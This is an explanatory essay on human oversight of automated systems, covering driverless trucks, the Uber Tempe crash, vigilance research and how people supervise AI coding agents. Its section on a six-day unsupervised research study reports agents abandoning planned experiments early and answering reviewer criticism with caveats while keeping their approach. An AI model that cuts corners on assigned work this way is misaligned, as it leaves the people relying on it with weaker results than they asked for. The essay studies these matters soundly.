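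The driving record was weak evidence because, by the rule of three, 6,000 miles without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above about one in 2,000 miles. The tests covered far more situations, but PACCAR's stated concern was its own parts, so Aurora's confidence in its software didn't fully address the request. PACCAR may also have worried about its reputation. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) includes a photograph of Aurora's first driverless lorry with the Peterbilt badge missing, although that doesn't establish PACCAR's motive.

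Accounts of the observer's job differed. Urmson wrote that the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the software would still pull over by itself if necessary. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both could be true if Aurora planned for the software to do all the driving but left the steering wheel and pedals working. The difference would matter after a crash, when investigators would ask whether the observer should have braked.

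Aurora then looked for a vehicle it could run without this condition. In October 2025 it announced plans for a fleet of lorries from another manufacturer, International, which would not need a "partner-requested observer" (FreightWaves, *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*). Aurora bought the lorries itself and had another company, Roush, fit the equipment. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported on 22 July that they were running with nobody behind the wheel.

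PACCAR's chief executive said that same month that the company still had no plan to take drivers out of its autonomous lorries, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora was then operating 25 lorries, only a handful of which were the new Internationals. By late October, Aurora expected to have 200 driverless lorries running by the end of the year.

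Aurora also had to deal with a federal rule that requires the driver of a lorry stopped on the roadside to place warning triangles around it, which a driverless lorry can't do. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the regulator granted an exemption allowing flashing beacons on the cab instead. Road safety groups and an association of independent drivers opposed this. The rule had required a person only to place the triangles, so beacons could replace that person, but they could not replace the German supervisor, who decides whether a vehicle may break a rule.

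The observer's return supports Mindell's claim that operators come back after real use, but only for PACCAR's lorries. About fourteen months later, Aurora was running another manufacturer's lorries with nobody behind the wheel. The episode also shows that a person's presence can be poor evidence of how good the driving software is, because Aurora removed the observer by changing its supplier as well as its equipment.

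Insurers can require a person in much the same way. Some small business jets are approved to fly with one pilot, but an insurer will often insist that an owner who is new to the type fly with a more experienced pilot at first. The second pilot reduces the risk of an accident that the insurer would have to pay for. The insurer usually drops the requirement once the owner has flown enough hours to show that the risk has fallen.

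### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 another supplier tried to insist on human involvement. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the US Department of Defense was using, refused to remove a contractual restriction on fully autonomous weapons. The dispute also covered mass surveillance, but the two sides' arguments about weapons concerned reliability and authority.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He argued that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

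The department said it had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. But it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

So neither side was publicly asking for a fully autonomous weapon at the time. They disagreed about who should decide when such a weapon was reliable enough. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials make that decision after testing. Anthropic's restriction would have given the company a veto as well.

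Anthropic had a reasonable case on reliability, because a model's developer may know about weaknesses that its customer has not found, but that knowledge doesn't give a private company the authority to decide how a country fights. The department's argument about authority also has a weakness, because the department can revise Directive 3000.09, its own policy, without a vote in Congress. A promise to follow existing rules therefore gives outsiders limited assurance about future use.

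Amodei's reliability argument would also weaken as models improved. His point about oversight might last longer, since even a very accurate weapon needs someone to set its limits and answer for its use. But a supplier's condition works only while the customer needs that supplier. Aurora changed lorry manufacturers to avoid PACCAR's condition, and a defence department can look for another AI company.

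### When the person absorbs the blame

Requiring a person to answer for a machine can be unfair if that person has little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

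One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall and did not recover. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes, but she objects that much of the public discussion focused more on those mistakes than on the automation, which had given the pilots little practice at this kind of flying and then handed them control in an emergency.

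In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

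Vasquez had a brake pedal and would probably have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road, so she was partly to blame. This makes the case less clear than one in which the operator could have done nothing. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Vasquez was the only one to receive a criminal penalty.

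The German supervisor could be in a similar position. If the vehicle's camera misses a cyclist behind the parked van, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that looks safe on the screen. The supervisor's insurance would pay for the damage, but to establish who made the mistake, investigators would need a record of what the vehicle sent and how long the supervisor had to decide.

### Humanwashing, and the defence of a named overseer

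Companies can also mention a human overseer to make a system sound safer than it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They think the phrase "human in the loop" encourages it, because it doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect.

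They also object to the word "loop", because decision software usually lacks the feedback found in remotely controlled robots. Software that scores a loan application, for example, usually decides without measuring the result and correcting itself. A bank employee may be "in the loop" only in the everyday sense of being informed of the decision. The phrase still fits if the employee has to approve the decision first.

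The law can give companies a reason to be vague about the human's role in a decision. The EU's data protection rules give people special protection against important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might add an employee who approves everything and claim that the decision was not fully automated. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded some systems in which a human played a role.

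In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Involving an employee who simply follows the score would not necessarily exempt the lender from the rules on automated decisions.

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues more broadly that oversight rules let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch its errors. He thinks there is poor evidence that overseers catch such errors. *Humanwashing* is a short argument rather than a survey of companies, so it can't show how common the practice is.

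Defenders of oversight rules can reply that naming an overseer creates a duty to design for intervention. If an official at the benefits office must be able to reverse a refusal, the software has to show the relevant facts, leave enough time to read them, and provide a way to change the result. A maker who expected nobody to intervene could leave all of this out. After a wrongful refusal, missing controls would be evidence against the maker or the office, and would give the official a defence against being blamed for the system's failure.

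Article 14 makes the system's maker responsible for designing it for human oversight, while Article 26 makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseer's training and authority. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, draw on interviews with 18 senior practitioners to propose that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its oversight, record-keeping and technical safeguards can support. They have not yet tested whether organisations that do this get better results.

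The reply is much weaker if nobody checks that the overseer can intervene in practice. Green wants government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. EASA's treatment of smaller crews comes close to this, since manufacturers must show that their replacement for the second pilot is good enough. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the makers of many high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. They can easily demonstrate a stop button, but it is much harder to show that an official reviewing 200 cases a day would have the time and confidence to use it.

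## What the returning operator can and cannot do

An official who reviews 200 decisions a day, nearly all of them correct, has a difficult job even with a good stop button. The best-known explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating most of an operator's work can make the rest of it harder.

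Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. An expert who has spent several years only watching may control the plant like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills.

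Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

A company may install a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Human judgement is a doubtful check on these decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them.

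Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. This complicates Mindell's claim that operators return. A returning operator may be less able to help as the machine improves, even if the machine still needs one.

Her paper relies more on argument than on measurement, but there is now some evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared periods of only three months each, and the patients or the doctors'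 workloads may have changed between them, so the software may not explain the whole drop.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes specialists for treating variation in how people work as a fault to be controlled, when training, procedures and automation would seldom succeed without it. The planners who drove Perseverance sideways up a loose slope showed how such variation can be useful. Bainbridge similarly noted that managers train operators to follow instructions, then depend on them to think for themselves because written procedures can't cover everything. But the rover's planners had regular practice and time to think, which the operators Bainbridge worried about lack.

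### Watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial, one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. The test lasted two hours.

In results Mackworth published in 1948, people missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second. After that, performance declined only slightly. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the decline.

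Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The claim is too strong, since Mackworth's watchers still caught more than 70 per cent of the jumps at the end. That detection rate might be good enough for checking biscuits on a conveyor belt, but not for spotting pedestrians.

The test may also make watching look easier than it is in practice. A double jump came every two and a half minutes on average, while good automation may run for weeks without a serious fault. Research on automation complacency, or too little checking of a system that is usually right, suggests that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

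Complacency differs somewhat from tiredness. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task. The participants seem to have given their attention to the tasks that needed it, which is sensible while the automation works but makes its failures easier to miss.

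### Taking over after a failure

A person who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, which covers seeing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this problem with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, helped to choose the route. The experiment had five levels of control, from fully manual to fully automated. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who had left the work to the program had seen the relevant facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively following the problem instead of actively working on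 it.

Endsley and David Kaber then compared ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with 30 participants. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation was working. After a failure, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments on levels of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it lowered situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

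Automation can still be worthwhile despite these losses, because routine work takes up far more hours than failures do. The losses may also be smaller among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 finding no such trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control room simulators.

### The crash in Tempe, second by second

Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe involved most of these problems. Software was driving a modified Volvo at about 44 mph as Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road. Vasquez was alone in the car and was supposed to watch the road. The table is based on the 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

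| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Kept driving, close to the 45 mph limit | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar, about 350 feet away; classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
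| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; held back braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
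| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when she took the wheel | Began to steer left at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along a lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

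Uber had limited the car's emergency braking in several ways, including switching off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to take commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, got similar results on a test track with a dummy and a standard car.

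Uber's software was also set to wait one second before braking hard, in case it had detected a danger that wasn't there. It did not alert the operator when this wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just to reduce the speed of the impact.

A rough calculation shows how much this last rule mattered. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of

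*v*²/(2*a*).

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the Volvo was going 43.2 mph and was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity), which gives a stopping distance of about 68 feet. Uber had limited the software to 0.71 *g*, which gives about 87 feet. Because the software could not prevent the crash within that limit, the rule kept it from braking hard at all. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even an unrestricted car would probably have hit her, but much more slowly.

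Uber was relying on Vasquez to act instead. The alert came too late to help her, since nobody can stop a car in a fifth of a second. She had to notice Herzberg without help, and the NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere", which may be how it seemed to her, since she had looked up a second before the crash.

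The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where it later happened, without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. That seems a little generous, since she broke the rules deliberately by streaming a programme, whereas Mackworth's watchers were trying to do their job. But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it checked its in-car video only occasionally. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash. Blaming Vasquez alone, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, would have left the next operator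 with the same badly designed job.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Other operators don't have to watch continuously but make the final decision after software offers a suggestion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

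The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent.

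Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Some simple algebra shows why this becomes harder as the AI improves. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Their combined accuracy is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is better than *a* only if

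(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

If an AI is right 73 per cent of the time, an official improves overall accuracy only if *c*, the share of the AI's bad decisions the official catches, is more than 2.7 times *s*, the share of its good decisions the official wrongly reverses. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *s*. An official who wrongly reversed only 1 per cent of that AI's good decisions would need to catch 99 per cent of its bad ones just to keep accuracy the same.

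An accuracy score counts all mistakes as equally serious. If wrongly refusing a benefit does 50 times as much harm as wrongly granting one, an overseer who catches some of the wrong refusals could be useful even while making more mistakes in total. The score also leaves out the claimant's interest in having someone to appeal to.

The experiments varied widely, and most involved choosing between fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations. That gain could be due to chance, but it differed from the result for decisions by a statistically significant amount. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so a human reviewer would probably lower the AI's accuracy on more tasks now.

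### When to step in

More recent work suggests that an operator's experience matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

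Novices stepped in earliest, often because the robot had paused. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself and then sent it away from the obstacle. The robot covered more ground with help from experienced or moderately experienced operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored, and few people noticed.

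The novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while people with moderate experience rated theirs at only 4.2. A manager who chose supervisors by their confidence could therefore pick a novice over someone with more experience.

There were only five experienced operators, and eight of the 27 participants did not give usable confidence ratings. The statistical analysis also appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Because the participants knew the robot would run into trouble, the experiment can't show how well an expert would do after hours without a problem.

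### Which remedies have measured effects

Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. The experiment did not test whether such requests would improve the results, but driving simulators provide good evidence that warnings help. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and were faster with a warning sound or vibration than with only a visual signal or none.

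An operator who responds quickly may still perform badly. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse. The time needed depends on the task. A few seconds may be enough to steer around a stopped car, while a plant operator may need the half-hour that Bainbridge described.

A person is also more likely to improve the result when the system asks for help. Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time in the cases it refers to a person. In those cases, the person improves the result as long as *c* is greater than *s*. This is a good reason to use remote assistants as Waymo does, but the system has to detect its own uncertainty. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, but these changes did not trigger an alert.

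Practice can also help operators detect failures and take over faster. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated engine system while doing other tasks in a flight simulator. Those who ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes partway through then detected significantly more automation failures than those whose engine task stayed automated throughout. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment.

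Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on a simulator where this was impractical. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

The evidence on displays of uncertainty is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But in a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty took control faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road, possibly because they were using the display to decide when to pay attention, which works only if the display is accurate.

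Dividing the work between the person and the AI in advance, so that nobody has to check everything, seems promising but has had little testing. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task. Across those three, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the difference could easily be chance.

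Bainbridge proposed dividing the work between operator and machine according to how much time there is to respond. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop by itself. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

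By this rule, Uber should have left the last second of braking to the car. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed all three changes but had test results only for the braking.

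## AI agents: how much human help remains in software work

Uber's operators had only seconds to correct their cars. A programmer supervising an AI agent usually has much longer, because most faulty code does no harm until somebody uses it, and automatic tests catch many mistakes before then. Software should therefore be one of the easier places to let a machine work alone.

### What an agent does, and where people come in

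A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through a program that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running code or sending a message, and returns the results.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the shop's code for the parts that handle payments, writes a short plan and runs a test that reproduces the fault. It edits a file and runs the test again. If the test still fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. This is a closed loop like the thermostat's, with test results in place of temperature readings.

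The programmer can take part in an agent's work at four points. She sets the task. She may have to approve individual steps, such as deleting a file, before the agent takes them, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the agent gets stuck, she may supply a password or point out that it is looking in the wrong place. At the end, she or a colleague decides whether to accept the change. The agent can still be fully autonomous if she sets the task, but not if the work needs a person at any of the other three points to continue or take effect.

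### Why half the attempts is not enough

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks (mostly in software) and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to estimate the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

When METR published its first estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, this horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes. The same model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

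*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons give *b* ≈ 0.58. Extending the same curve gives about two minutes for 95 per cent success and seven seconds for 99 per cent. Nobody should take the last two numbers literally, since a few faulty test tasks could distort that end of the curve. But they suggest how much shorter the tasks become when a user demands high reliability.

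METR reports large uncertainties in these measurements. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. In January 2026 it revised the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes using a new set of tasks, and in March it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, the strongest model it had tested had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

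An agent that succeeds half the time can still be useful to someone who checks its work. Let *w* be the time a programmer needs to do a task herself, and *v* the time she needs to explain it to the agent and check the result. If she redoes every failure by hand, she spends on average

*v* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

For a five-hour task with *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 1 hour, this comes to 3.5 hours, so the agent saves her 1.5 hours. But if she leaves ten such tasks running overnight, she won't know in the morning which five failed, so she has to check all ten.

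If nobody checks the agent's work, it is worth using only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the probability of success, *G* the gain from a success and *L* the loss from a failure. At a 50 per cent success rate, the loss must be smaller than the gain, which is unlikely for a shop's payment system. At 99 per cent, the loss could be almost 99 times the gain.

Running the agent again helps only on tasks that it sometimes solves. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance, ten attempts would almost certainly include a success, but an agent may also average 50 per cent by always solving some tasks and never solving others. Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt, and the shop's tests detect only the faults that their writers thought of. Longer runs give small errors more chances to compound, as in the calculation for Deep Space 1.

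### Agents at work

Companies tend to let deployed agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on 86 surveyed systems that were in production or on trial with users. Of the 60 builders in this group who reported how far their agents ran alone, 68 per cent said at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps.

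The systems came from 26 fields, including software, banking and health care. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers had set the order of the agent's steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in computer systems but can only write reports for engineers to act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment, with automatic checks before any change reached the real system.

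Pausing for a person causes these companies little trouble. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some worked through their tasks overnight. People also checked the output in 74 per cent of the 31 systems whose builders answered that question. Coding agents are unusual in having tests that can quickly detect mistakes. The developers of the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed.

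Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. Their results also fit a more temporary explanation. The builders called reliability their main difficulty and restricted their agents to improve it, and better models would weaken that reason for restricting them. The answers date from 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Still, the drop in steps between prototype and product is what Mindell's claim predicts, although the survey compared different systems rather than following the same ones into service.

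Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better evidence of change over time, because the company could analyse how people used its own programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code requests approval for each action, but users can approve everything in advance. Newer users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed around 750 sessions.

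Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop.) Many experienced users had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is probably part of the explanation, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give each turn more chances to go wrong.

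Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic compares this with METR's horizon of nearly five hours and concludes that people allow agents less freedom than the models can handle. It acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, since METR's is the time a person would need for a task and Anthropic's is the time the agent runs. The conclusion also depends on what "handle" means, because an agent would fail half the time on tasks at METR's horizon, and it is reasonable for users not to leave it alone with them.

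Claude Code's reasons for stopping suggest which kinds of human help might last. When it stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to obtain passwords or other access in 12 per cent, and to get approval in 11 per cent. So about seven in ten of these stops concerned what the user wanted or would permit. A better model might guess the user's wishes more often, but someone still has to decide what it may access.

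Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of their interruptions. Another 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Better software could remove many of these interruptions. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Robotaxi companies withhold this kind of record. The Anthropic data cover only a few months at one company, whose employees know the product unusually well, but a decline that continued to zero would be evidence against Mindell.

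### Six days without a supervisor

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all the supervision. They chose the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

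The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so the engineering went better than most had expected. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

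The agents started with ideas much like the human researchers'. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It settled on the first after five hours, when quick tests looked promising, and ignored the other two.

Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticised. The reviewer built into the agents' own system never accepted a draft. Both agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept their basic approach. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

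A supervisor might have improved the first project with a short instruction at the fifth hour to try the other methods. The agent was technically able to do the experiments, so the supervisor would have been helping with planning. Nobody tested whether the instruction would have been enough to produce a good paper.

The agents had some human help. The researchers repaired a fault in the software connecting the model to its tools, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Bias seems unlikely to account for the low scores, even though the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, because their criticisms were specific. For example, one agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in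 similar ways on one of the questions. The study covered only two questions, so it can't establish how often agents fail at research.

### Much more code, slightly more software

If agents write code faster than people can check and release it, the remaining human work can limit the whole process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Some developers used tools that complete a line as they type, some used agents that work alongside them, and some used agents that finish a task alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

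| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and zero would mean that it can't do so at all.

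A simplified version of their model helps to explain what 0.25 implies. Let *X* be the amount of code waiting for review and *H* the effort available to review it, with both equal to 1 before the AI tools arrive. If the two count equally, finished output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *X* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output can't exceed 1.26. A company in this position would gain far more from speeding up review than from generating more code.

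Demirer and colleagues did not measure reviewers' hours, so the bottleneck is an inference. Some of the extra commits may be smaller pieces of the same work, and each release may contain more changes than before. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, though the researchers compared each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

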